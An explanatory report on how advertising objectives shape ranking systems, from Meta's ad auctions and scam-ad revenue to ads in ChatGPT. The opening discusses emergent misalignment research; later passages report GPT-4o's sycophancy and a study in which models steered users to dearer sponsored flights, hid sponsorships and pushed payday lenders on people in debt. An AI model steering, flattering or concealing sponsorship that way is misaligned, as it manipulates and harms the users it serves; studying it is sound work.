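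Betley and colleagues also tested models trained to comply with harmful requests, which are probably closer to a model with minimal refusals. These models accepted far more harmful requests than the models trained on insecure code, but rarely gave misaligned answers to the unrelated questions. This is evidence against the fear that a model trained to refuse less would become generally malicious, but it does not address Khlaaf's concern that the model will do what it is told.

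Even if a military version develops such a problem, its developer might be able to correct it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's normal behaviour. But the developer would first have to notice the problem, by putting unrelated questions to both the military version and the model it came from. None of these studies made that comparison with a model that an armed force uses. Anthropic could do so with Claude Gov, but in its announcement it said only that the models had "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models, and gave no results.

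## How advertising auctions train systems to find clicks

A business that advertises on Facebook can choose the result it wants from a menu, and Meta then uses its models to find the people most likely to provide it. The customer sets part of the models' objective each time it places an ad, so no contract has to mention that objective. The Pentagon, by contrast, has to negotiate with AI companies over how their models behave.

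### The steps of an auction

An ad auction is an automatic contest that decides which ad a person sees. Search engines and social platforms hold one when they have space for an ad, and ChatGPT now has one too. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) describes how the auction works on Facebook. The advertiser supplies the ad, chooses an audience, sets a budget and picks a goal, such as views, clicks or sales. Facebook usually bids on the advertiser's behalf. When Facebook has space to show a user an ad, the ads whose audience includes that user compete for it.

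The highest bid doesn't always win. An advertiser who offers $10 a click pays nothing if nobody clicks, so the platform also needs to predict the response. Meta's *Bidding overview*, a guide for software developers, explains that the company combines the bid with the probability of the result the advertiser wants. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the full formula:

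total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely this person is to click or do whatever else the advertiser chose as its goal. The quality score estimates how good the ad's pictures and text are. The ad with the highest total value wins the auction.

In a common type of auction, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. An ad that people are likely to click can therefore win cheaply, and Facebook has told advertisers that ads with higher relevance scores cost less to deliver. Advertisers can't easily check what they are charged, because Meta does not report its bids for individual users. Plaintiffs in a proposed class action accuse Meta of secretly changing the auction so that advertisers paid more than the company had promised. *Meta Must Face Contract Claim In Facebook Ad Pricing Suit* (Eslinger,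 2026) reports that a judge allowed the contract claim to continue in May 2026.

Finally, the platform records whether the person clicked the ad. It uses these records to train the next version of the model, which predicts clicks a little better and so gets advertisers more of them.

### An ad for debt relief

Suppose a debt-relief company bids $5 a click and asks to reach all adults. The model predicts a click rate of 1% for most people and 4% for people in financial distress. A rival ad scores 0.08 for everyone, and both ads have a quality score of zero.

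| Viewer | Predicted click rate | Debt-relief ad's score | Rival's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | 1% | 0.05 | 0.08 | Rival |
| People in financial distress | 4% | 0.20 | 0.08 | Debt relief |

The debt-relief ad reaches only people in financial distress, though nobody targeted them. The model doesn't need a "financial distress" category to find them, because it could use their earlier clicks on loan ads or other habits that go along with money trouble. The company pays $2 a click for these people (0.08 ÷ 0.04), but would have to bid more than $8 a click to show the ad to anyone else.

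The next model then learns from an unbalanced record. If the ad appears 10,000 times, the platform gets about 400 clicks from people in distress and no data on how anyone else would respond. Suppose the model predicts that a group of pensioners would click 1% of the time, when they would actually click 2% of the time. The ad beats its rival at any predicted rate above 1.6%, so they would see it if the prediction were right. Because they don't, the platform gets no data that would correct the mistake. A platform can fix this by occasionally showing ads at random, which costs it some revenue.

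Showing debt relief ads to people in debt may be sensible, but clicks don't measure whether the company reduced anyone's debts or took a fee and disappeared. Choosing completed applications as the goal would bring the objective closer to what the company wants, but it still wouldn't account for what the customer needs.

A platform could use the quality score to account for the difference. To keep the ad away from people in distress, it would have to lower the ad's score by more than 0.12. The platform sets the size of that deduction, which works like the weight λ in the earlier example of a developer choosing between users and revenue.

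### Job and housing ads

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to find out how much the delivery system changes an ad's audience. They advertised 11 kinds of job, using five pictures for each, and linked the ads to real job listings. All the ads ran for the same 24 hours, with the same bidding strategy and target audience.

Facebook reports the gender of the people an ad reaches but not their race, so the researchers built their audience from North Carolina voter records. They took white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, which let them infer a viewer's probable race from location. About 10% of the ads went to people outside these areas, whose race the researchers could not infer.

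Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% women, and ads for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black. Some housing ads reached an audience that was more than 72% Black, while others reached one that was about 51% Black. Since the job ads competed for the same people at the same time, rival advertisers' spending can't explain why one job's audience differed so much from another's.

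Competition does matter when budgets differ. In a separate test, the researchers ran identical ads with daily limits from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the audience at the lowest limit and less than 45% at the highest, probably because other advertisers were paying more to reach women. A small employer might therefore miss many women because it has little to spend.

The job ads could have become skewed because the first people to see them responded differently. To test the system's own predictions, Ali and colleagues chose pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent. Viewers saw a white square, but the image data was still in the file. When the ads could go to anyone in the United States, the audience was about 60% men for ads with hidden "masculine" pictures, compared with about 45% for the "feminine" ones. Nobody could have reacted to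 a picture they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have been classifying the images and choosing an audience accordingly.

The researchers tested only their own ads and do not claim that every lumber ad has the same audience. A skewed audience is not always a problem. If more men than women want to read about bodybuilding, most people will be happy with the result. It is a problem for job ads because a woman who would have applied to the lumber company never learns that she missed the ad. US law also prohibits discrimination in advertising jobs, housing and credit.

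### A legal limit inside the auction

The US housing department had already sued Facebook over housing ads when Ali and colleagues published their results, and Facebook had replied that there was "no evidence" that its delivery system played a part. The case went to the Justice Department, which settled with Meta in June 2022. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System for housing ads.

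Variance means the share of an ad's showings that would have to move between groups for the showings to match the mix of people eligible to see the ad. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and 40% of the showings go to men, the variance is 10%. When variance is too high, Meta's system raises or lowers the ad's bid for particular users. For housing ads with at least 1,000 showings, Meta had to keep variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of ads by gender and for 81% by estimated race. The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that the agreement on targets would keep Meta under court oversight until June 27, 2026.

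Imana and colleagues tested the system by running 36 pairs of identical ads, labelling one ad in each pair as housing so that the system would apply to it. In the race tests, the variance was above 10% for all 18 ads without the system and below 10% for all 18 ads with it. This is good evidence that different ads reached more similar audiences, but weaker evidence that Meta met the legal standard. The researchers had no access to Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the adjusted ads, and those ads were bound to look fairly close to their own average.

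Despite the improvement, ads under the system reached about 10% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost about 12% more. In four of the six pairs examined more closely, both groups saw less of the ad. A simpler method that split the ad's budget reached more people from every group at a lower cost, so the losses came from Meta's design rather than from fairness itself.

Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, without the same legal targets. Imana and colleagues tested the system with an ad for a hair product, whose audience was 60–65% Black with the system off. Labelling the ad as housing lowered that share to 43–44%, while labelling it as a job or credit ad lowered it only to 55–60%. The test used a single ad shown to three audiences, but it suggests that the legal target made Meta try harder.

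This kind of target is also a proxy. It counts showings rather than people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as balanced. It also counts every ad equally, no matter how often it is shown. Using a sample of political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that if Meta left out the largest 19% of ads, as the race target would allow, almost 79% of all showings would go uncorrected. They did not find that Meta had done this.

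The settlement covered only housing. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) warned that skewed delivery might also affect education, insurance and healthcare. In February 2025 a civil rights group sued Meta, alleging that its system steered ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public colleges towards white users. A Washington, D.C., court refused to dismiss the case that July, according to *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*, from the Washington Lawyers' Committee, which represents the group. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

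### Meta's papers on scam advertising

Fraudsters who pay for clicks are also customers, and the auction will find people likely to click on their scams. In November 2025, Reuters used internal Meta documents to describe how the company dealt with this. The reporting won a Pulitzer Prize and appears in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

Late in 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion ads a day that showed clear signs of fraud. According to Meta's documents, anyone who clicked on a scam ad was likely to see more of them, because the system treated the click as a sign of interest. A model trained to predict clicks can therefore direct scam ads to likely victims even if nobody intends it to.

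Meta banned an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. For a company that could only ban an advertiser or do nothing, this threshold would make sense if wrongly banning an honest business were 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster alone (0.95 ÷ 0.05). A high threshold protects honest businesses, which may depend on their ads. But among advertisers with a 90% chance of being fraudulent, Meta would keep nine fraudsters for every honest business.

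Meta had another option, which it called "penalty bids". It charged suspected fraudsters more to win an auction, hoping to make scams less profitable and less common. In the debt-relief example, the effect depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose the platform suspects the company of fraud and cuts its score among people in distress from 0.20 to 0.10. The ad still beats its rival's 0.08, but the company now pays $4 a click instead of $2. The same people see the ad and the platform earns twice as much. If the platform cuts the score to 0.06 instead, the ad loses and isn't shown.

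Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests after Meta introduced penalty bids showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, the penalties were large enough to push out some scams and brought Meta no net gain. According to the documents, higher prices offset part of the lost revenue.

The clearest evidence that revenue concerns limited Meta's enforcement is a document from February 2025. According to the document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue in the first half of the year, or about $135 million. That is roughly 1.5% of the income Meta had attributed to scams and banned goods. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake also counted toward the limit, which gave the team another reason for caution.

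Stone disputed much of this account. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's plan to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 gives this some support. Meta also wouldn't lose all the income from an ad it removed, because the next advertiser would take the space.

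Meta's experience in China suggests that it could have done more to stop banned ads. In 2024 a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese ad revenue that came from such ads from 19% to 9% in about six months. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Reuters reported that Meta disbanded the team after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, intervened. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

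The pressure came from Meta's dependence on its total income, which includes fraudsters' money, rather than from requests by advertisers. Honest companies dislike appearing next to scams, as Stone pointed out, and they may have to bid against fraudsters for space.

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta had not done enough to limit scam ads. Meta rejected the findings and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many scam ads Meta missed. The Commission is still examining whether Meta's business model hinders its fight against fraud, according to The Insider's *Еврокомиссия обвинила Meta в нарушении законодательства ЕС из-за дипфейков и мошеннической рекламы* ("European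 Commission accuses Meta of breaking EU law over deepfakes and scam ads"). Meta wants verified advertisers to provide 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew*.

### From clicks to time spent

A platform can hold more auctions if people stay longer. If it shows one ad a minute at an average price of one cent, a person who stays for 40 minutes instead of 30 brings in 40 cents instead of 30. Advertising therefore gives the company a reason to fill the rest of the page with posts that hold attention, even though no advertiser pays for those posts.

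Many platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning actions such as replying, sharing or watching. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten such actions, including whether a user would stay on a post for at least two minutes. In Twitter's earlier experiments, people spent more time on the site when posts were ranked this way than when they appeared in date order.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether users preferred the posts that Twitter's engagement ranking chose for them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten posts the ranking would have shown each person, plus the ten latest posts from accounts that person followed. They mixed the posts together and asked the person about each one, including whether they wanted to see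 more like it. The table shows how responses to the engagement-ranked posts differed from responses to the latest posts, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Wish to see similar posts, all subjects | +0.06 |
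| Wish to see similar posts, politics only | −0.18 |

People liked the engagement ranking's choices very slightly more overall, but for political posts it chose more of what they said they did not want. Time spent was a reasonable proxy for satisfaction with posts in general but a poor one for political posts.

Stated preferences are an imperfect measure too, since someone may claim to prefer calm political discussion and still enjoy an argument. Milli and colleagues also built a third ranking from users' answers. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement ranking, but mainly because it removed posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A platform that gave people what they asked for might therefore leave them with a more one-sided view of politics.

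This may be partly because the researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from. When they used hostility to break ties between posts a user had rated equally, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more posts from their own side.

The lasting effect on users is uncertain. The survey measured reactions immediately after reading, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that changed people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between political groups. Those experiments could not show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's ranking and writers no longer gained readers by being angry.

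The study doesn't establish that advertising caused Twitter to rank posts this way, and the researchers left ads out of the posts they collected. A subscription company also wants people to keep using its service, since those who stop may cancel. But it earns the same monthly fee from someone who visits for ten minutes a day as from someone who stays for two hours, while a company paid by advertisers usually earns more from the second person. Advertising therefore gives a company a stronger reason to maximise the time people spend on its service, although a company without ads might choose the same objective.

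## Advertising inside chatbots

A chatbot company shows ads alongside its own answers, unlike social media companies, which show them among other people's posts. People use chatbot answers to choose products, jobs and medical treatments, so it matters whether advertisers can influence those answers. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, for logged-in American adults on its Free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers, and never let them influence what ChatGPT says.

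OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. More than 600 advertisers had joined by late March, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads hit 100m in six weeks*. On August 31, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ads had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue, a rate of about $83 million a month. By October it had over 100,000 advertisers, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), and its ads reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* reports that OpenAI hopes for $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030, a hundred times the August rate.

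### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

Two OpenAI engineers, Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, explained the system on October 21 in *How we built ChatGPT’s novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*. In one example, a person asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products. ChatGPT answers both questions as usual, while a separate language model, which OpenAI calls the orchestrator, reads the conversation and writes a search query such as "shoes appropriate for hiking trip". Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* points out that the person never connected the two questions. If the person has left personalisation on, the orchestrator also considers past conversations, except for information that OpenAI treats as sensitive.

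The system turns the conversation into lists of numbers that represent its meaning and looks for ads with similar lists. It then filters the ads it finds, scores them and enters the best in an auction. As on Facebook, the ad with the highest bid can lose to one that the system scores as more relevant. Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for OpenAI's ads, told AdExchanger that the pricing is "very similar" to a second-price auction, where the winner pays just enough to win. The system can also show no ad, which the engineers call "an ordinary, successful outcome".

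OpenAI trains the orchestrator to check an ad's value to the user first, and to consider its value to the advertiser only if the ad passes. This check guarantees a minimum value to the user but doesn't favour the most useful ad. Suppose three ads score 4, 6 and 9 for user value and would earn OpenAI 10 cents, 5 cents and 1 cent. If an ad needs at least 5 to pass, and OpenAI shows whichever passing ad earns the most, the second ad wins. If OpenAI lowers the minimum to 4, the first ad wins, although it is the least useful of the three.

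The real system protects users more than the one in this example, since relevance still counts after an ad has passed the check. But the protection depends on how OpenAI measures user value. Awan said that people's brand preferences show up in models that predict clicks and purchases. If OpenAI also counts those predictions as evidence of user value, the check and the auction will select for much the same thing.

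### What the separation prevents

By Osmundson's account, OpenAI uses different models and different code for ads and answers. If the system works as described, an advertiser can't buy a mention in an answer, and clicks on ads don't train the model that writes the answers. Awan has said that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). If one model did both jobs, a click on the hiking shoes could reward it for the advice that came before, and over many conversations it would learn to give advice that sells shoes. Separating the two also keeps a fault in the ad system from delaying ChatGPT's reply.

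Information still passes from the conversation to the ad system. Someone who asks for help with a résumé may see an ad for a graphic design service. Awan gave AdExchanger the example of someone who wants hiking shoes and, days later, sees an ad for discounted ones while asking ChatGPT to revise a work email. Advertisers don't see the conversations, or even the orchestrator's search queries, but OpenAI can learn what people do after they leave. *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop*, by the outside researcher Buchodi, examines data sent to the phones of consenting users. It describes tracking code on merchants' websites that reports which products a visitor looks at. A cookie that connects the visitor to the ad lasts 30 days.

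Buchodi also observed that ads arrived in the same data stream as the answer, but as separate items with their own format. This fits OpenAI's description but doesn't rule out a subtler influence, because data sent to a phone doesn't show how OpenAI trained its models or chose which one to release. Osmundson found no independent evidence that the separation works as OpenAI describes. Asking ChatGPT doesn't help either. When a reporter did so in February for AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*, OpenAI said the chatbot's answer was wrong.

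Managers can also change what advertisers get without connecting the two systems. During the February test, OpenAI did not allow ads near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. In October Datta told AdExchanger that OpenAI's models distinguish between people discussing their own mental health, who should see no ads, and people learning about mental illness, who might. Ads seem reasonable for a student writing an essay, but people often ask about their own symptoms as if they were just curious, so the software has to guess whether a question is personal. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* had already asked how a language model could recognise every sensitive subject among billions of personal questions.

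### Paying for clicks, sales and conversations

At first, advertisers could pay only for views, according to Digiday. In May, OpenAI introduced payment per click and a tool that let businesses buy ads without going through its sales staff, according to its announcement, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). By the end of August, most campaigns used bids based on clicks or on later results, such as sales.

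The change affects which conversations are worth the most to OpenAI. Suppose it shows an ad for hiking boots 1,000 times to people chatting about national parks, who click twice and buy nothing. It shows the same ad 1,000 times to people comparing boots, who click 20 times and buy two pairs. With some invented prices, OpenAI would earn:

| The advertiser pays | Chats about national parks | Chats comparing boots |
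|---|---|---|
| $20 per 1,000 views | $20 | $20 |
| $3 per click | $6 | $60 |
| $40 per sale | $0 | $80 |

When advertisers pay per view, OpenAI earns more by showing more ads in any kind of conversation. If they pay per click or sale instead, it has a reason to identify people who are about to buy something and to attract more conversations with them. OpenAI might therefore improve ChatGPT's help with shopping before its help with poetry, even if no advertiser influenced an answer.

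Sales are a better measure than clicks of what most advertisers want, but counting sales requires OpenAI to track people on other companies' websites.

In late summer OpenAI added custom audiences, which let a business upload email addresses, phone numbers or advertising identifiers from Android phones and show ads to the matching ChatGPT users. Until then, who saw an ad had depended mostly on the conversation. 404 Media tested the feature, and The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей, которые загружают рекламодатели* ("Ads in ChatGPT are matched using personal data that advertisers upload") summarises the results. A business can target the people on a list only if it has more than 25,000 matches, but can use a shorter list to exclude people. OpenAI said it usually deletes the files within a day and doesn't tell advertisers who matched. It had promised in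 February to prevent narrow targeting, and the minimum makes it hard to aim an ad at one person, though a company with millions of customers will easily meet it.

Since October 30, the ad system has also rewritten headlines and descriptions to suit the conversation, unless advertisers opt out. Advertisers don't have to approve each version, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default*. OpenAI hasn't said that it selects versions by the clicks they get, but it has an obvious reason to try this, because it charges for clicks or results in most campaigns.

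Sponsored agents go furthest towards mixing ads and answers. OpenAI announced them in September in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A person who clicks an ad can chat with an agent that represents the business and draws on information the business chooses, such as a product list or a help centre. Colleen Coulter, who leads OpenAI's work with large advertisers, described these agents as the future of advertising in AI products. OpenAI's promise about independent answers covers ChatGPT's own replies but not a sponsored agent's, which are part of the ad. The person has chosen to talk to a business, as a shopper talks to a sales assistant, and a good agent may answer questions about sizes and returns better than a web page. But a shop would judge a sales assistant by sales, and researchers have begun to test how language models behave when asked to sell.

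### The pressure for more use

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned on the day the ad test began and explained her decision that week in an essay for the New York Times. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, and she expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's rules. But she worried about later versions, because the company was building a business that would give it strong reasons to override those rules. She argued that Facebook had also promised users control over their data and had weakened those promises as its ad business grew.

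Hitzig considered ChatGPT's position more delicate than Facebook's. People had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it wasn't being used to sell them anything. She suggested other ways to fund free access, such as charging businesses that use AI to replace workers. If OpenAI did carry ads, she wanted independent overseers with real power over how it used conversation data, or a trust that would manage the data for users.

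Some of what followed fits her prediction. Within nine months, OpenAI had added custom audiences and was considering ads in some conversations about mental illness. But it had described its February limits on sensitive subjects as rules for a test, so it didn't break an unconditional promise. As far as outsiders can tell, it has also kept its central promise that ads do not influence answers.

OpenAI replies that it doesn't use ads to keep people on ChatGPT longer. Awan told AdExchanger that the aim was "generating user value". Benji Shomair, the company's head of monetisation, said in AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* that OpenAI put users' trust first, value to users second and advertisers last, and that it had turned down some requests from its advertising partners.

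These statements describe OpenAI's intentions, and even if they are sincere, the company's income could still depend on how much people use ChatGPT. Digiday spoke to seven advertising executives, four of whom were seeing more ads in the app than before. They described a consistent pattern in which a person asks a question and gets an answer with an ad, then asks a follow-up question and gets another ad. Before 2026, each extra message from a non-paying user cost OpenAI money to process and earned nothing directly, but an ad can make that message profitable.

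If revenue rises in proportion to use, a new model that people use 5% more would add $50 million a year at the August rate, or $5 billion a year if OpenAI reaches its 2030 goal. This could matter even if nobody connected the answering model to the ad auction, because managers could prefer the version of ChatGPT that people used more.

A reward based on users' thumbs-up clicks contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025. Advertising was not the cause, since ChatGPT had no ads until more than nine months later, but the reward had a weakness that is also relevant to chatbots with ads, which is that users can rate advice before they know how it turns out. Someone who tells a chatbot about a plan to leave a steady job may click thumbs-up as soon as it calls the plan brave, and the click still counts if the plan fails six months later. Training on many such clicks rewards agreement along with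 good advice.

A count of follow-up questions would have the same weakness, because people continue conversations that flatter them as well as ones that help them. OpenAI's public evidence that ads are harmless isn't much better. In March it reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said that few people dismissed the ads, and in August it said that its measures remained strong. It gave no figures either time. Users who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o also liked it, so a model could get worse by becoming more flattering without any fall in trust.

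After the mistake, OpenAI said it would stop a launch over bad behaviour even when user ratings looked good. This rule would also protect against pressure from advertising, if the company keeps to it when a launch is worth a lot of money.

### Whether ads pay for free access

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that most people will never pay for ChatGPT. Shomair said that the company's mission of bringing advanced AI to everyone "actually requires [us] to build an ad business". About 95% of ChatGPT's 910 million weekly users were not paying in early 2026, according to Digiday's *OpenAI is building the ad tech stack it's currently borrowing*, and OpenAI was expected to spend about $15 billion more in cash that year than it took in. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, but the company seems to have changed its mind since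 then, at least partly because it needed the money.

At the August rate, ads would cover about a fifteenth of that $15 billion. OpenAI had offered a free version without ads for more than three years, using money from investors and paying customers. Ads were therefore not necessary for free access in 2026, although investors will not pay for it forever. OpenAI lets people on the Free plan turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. People who accept ads therefore get more messages than people who refuse them, but not necessarily more than they would have got if OpenAI had never introduced ads.

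*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) examines when advertising would improve the service for people who pay little or nothing. In its model, a single company offers several plans that differ in answer quality, amount of advertising and price. People differ in how much they value quality, and the company can't tell who values it most. Better answers cost more to produce but make the ads worth more. The ads make the answers less useful.

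That last assumption can hold even if ads never influence an answer. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI assistants, in which 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation. People who leave out details because they are worried about advertisers will get worse advice.

Without ads, the company has a reason to keep its cheapest plan poor. If it improves that plan, some people on expensive plans will move down unless their own price falls. Economists subtract this loss from what a person would pay for better quality, and call the result a virtual value:

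v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

F(θ) is the share of people who value quality at θ or less, and f(θ) is the density of people at θ. If people are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then F(θ) = θ and f(θ) = 1, so v(θ) = 2θ − 1. A person with θ = 0.4 would pay something for good answers but has a virtual value of −0.2, which means that each unit of quality provided to them would reduce the company's revenue from other customers by 0.2 more than it brought in. In this example, a company that sells only subscriptions gives the lower half of the market nothing useful.

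Advertising can make it profitable to serve the person with θ = 0.4 if ads earn more than 0.2 for each unit of quality, at least up to the point where better answers get expensive to produce. Ads would generally have to earn much more for somebody with θ = 0.1, whose virtual value is −0.8. The free-access argument is therefore sound when advertisers will pay enough for people whom subscriptions leave out, and when better answers make those people more valuable to advertisers.

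Advertising can benefit some people on the plans with the most ads while leaving people on the middle and ad-free plans worse off. When a company offers plans with ads alongside ad-free ones, it makes the middle plans worse than they would be under subscriptions alone, because ads reduce what people will pay for quality. People on ad-free plans then have a poorer alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same service.

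Ji and colleagues also find that a moderate limit on advertising can be better for consumers as a whole than no limit or a ban. The limit makes the cheaper plans more useful, and the remaining ads still help to pay for them. If computing gets cheaper, the company may show fewer ads but earn more from them, because better answers raise the value of each ad. Showing fewer ads would therefore not prove that a company depends on them less.

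The model assumes that better service makes ads more valuable, but doesn't estimate by how much. It also leaves out competition, which makes it harder for a company to raise the price of its ad-free plan because customers can go elsewhere.

### What OpenAI's rivals do

Meta, one of ChatGPT's main rivals, has taken a different approach to ads. It uses people's conversations with its AI features to personalise the ads they see across its apps. Those ads don't have to appear in the chat, so a promise to keep them separate from the answers would do little for someone who objects to advertisers benefiting from the conversation. Meta can also earn money from what people tell its assistant without making the assistant sell anything.

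*ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Google said in January 2026 it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. Google does show ads with AI Overviews, the written summaries at the top of its search results, and Ji and colleagues note that it chooses them using both the person's query and the text of the summary. Letting the answer influence the ad is less worrying than letting an ad influence the answer, but it means that summaries that mention products can attract better-paying ads than summaries that don't. Google also gives advertisers an approximation of what people were looking for in some AI searches, while OpenAI has told advertisers not to expect reports of this kind.

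Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads. It publicized the decision with Super Bowl commercials in which a trainer and a therapist interrupt their advice to sell something. Shomair called the commercials funny but said they did not reflect how ChatGPT works. Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February, so the promise, or at least the commercials, seems to have helped Anthropic's business.

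The promise was also easier for Anthropic to make because it earns most of its money from businesses and has far fewer non-paying users to support. Like any subscription company, Anthropic still wants its customers to renew, and a model that flatters them might make that more likely.

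## Experiments on language models that are asked or trained to sell

OpenAI says it keeps advertisers out of ChatGPT's answers, so ChatGPT isn't a test of what happens when a model has to advise a user and please a sponsor in the same reply. Researchers have tested this by putting a sponsor in an ordinary model's system prompt, and by training models on the messages that sold best. A prompt is easy to change back, but training may also change other behaviour unintentionally.

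### A sponsor in the system prompt

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from seven families, including Grok, GPT, Gemini and Claude. In most tests the model was the assistant for a flight-booking site that earned a commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged but did not require the model to favour those airlines, because the researchers wanted to see what each model would do. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the alternative. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's bias for or against an airline can't explain the results.

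They identified seven ways a sponsor's interests can conflict with a user's. The table gives some of the rates for each. The rates for favourable descriptions, undisclosed sponsorship and missing prices are based only on answers that mentioned the sponsored flight.

| What the model did | How often |
|---|---|
| Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Grok 4.1 Fast 83%, GPT-5.1 50%, Claude 4.5 Opus 28% |
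| Brought up a sponsored flight when the user had asked to book another airline | Grok 4.1 Fast 100%, GPT-5.1 88% |
| Described the sponsored flight more favourably | Grok 4.1 Fast 96%, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never |
| Did not disclose the sponsorship | Claude 4.5 Opus 98%, GPT-5.1 89% |
| Left out the price | Qwen 3 Next 24%, Claude 4.5 Opus 0% |
| Advertised a study service after solving the user's maths problem | Grok 4.1 Fast 47%, Claude 4.5 Opus 25%, GPT-5.1 0% |
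| Recommended a payday lender to somebody in financial trouble | GPT-5.1 71%, Claude 4.5 Opus 0–1% |

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. GPT-5.1 mentioned sponsored flights that the user hadn't requested in as many as 94% of trials when it reasoned before answering. These alternatives were much more expensive, though mentioning another airline can be helpful in other cases.

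No model did well on every test. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended payday lenders, yet it hid the sponsorship nearly every time it mentioned a sponsored flight. GPT-5.1 never advertised the study services but usually recommended the lenders. A company that tested its chatbot on only one of these conflicts would learn little about the others. Checking for false statements would not have helped either, because Wu and colleagues found no lies about the flights' prices, durations or stops.

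The results of the payday loan test are hard to attribute entirely to the instructions. The system prompt instructed models to promote the lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit", so a model could have complied without ever mentioning them.

Models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. This may be partly sensible, since an extra $600 matters less to a rich person. To separate concern for the customer from concern for the company, Wu and colleagues fitted an equation to the models' choices:

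log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b(c − s)/w + g·r·s

P is the probability of recommending the sponsored flight, c and s are the cheap and sponsored fares, w is the customer's wealth, and r is the commission rate. A high a means the model favours sponsors whatever the circumstances. A high b means it recommends the sponsored flight less often when the extra cost is large compared with the customer's wealth, and a high g means it responds to the company's income. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but they responded much less consistently to the commission.

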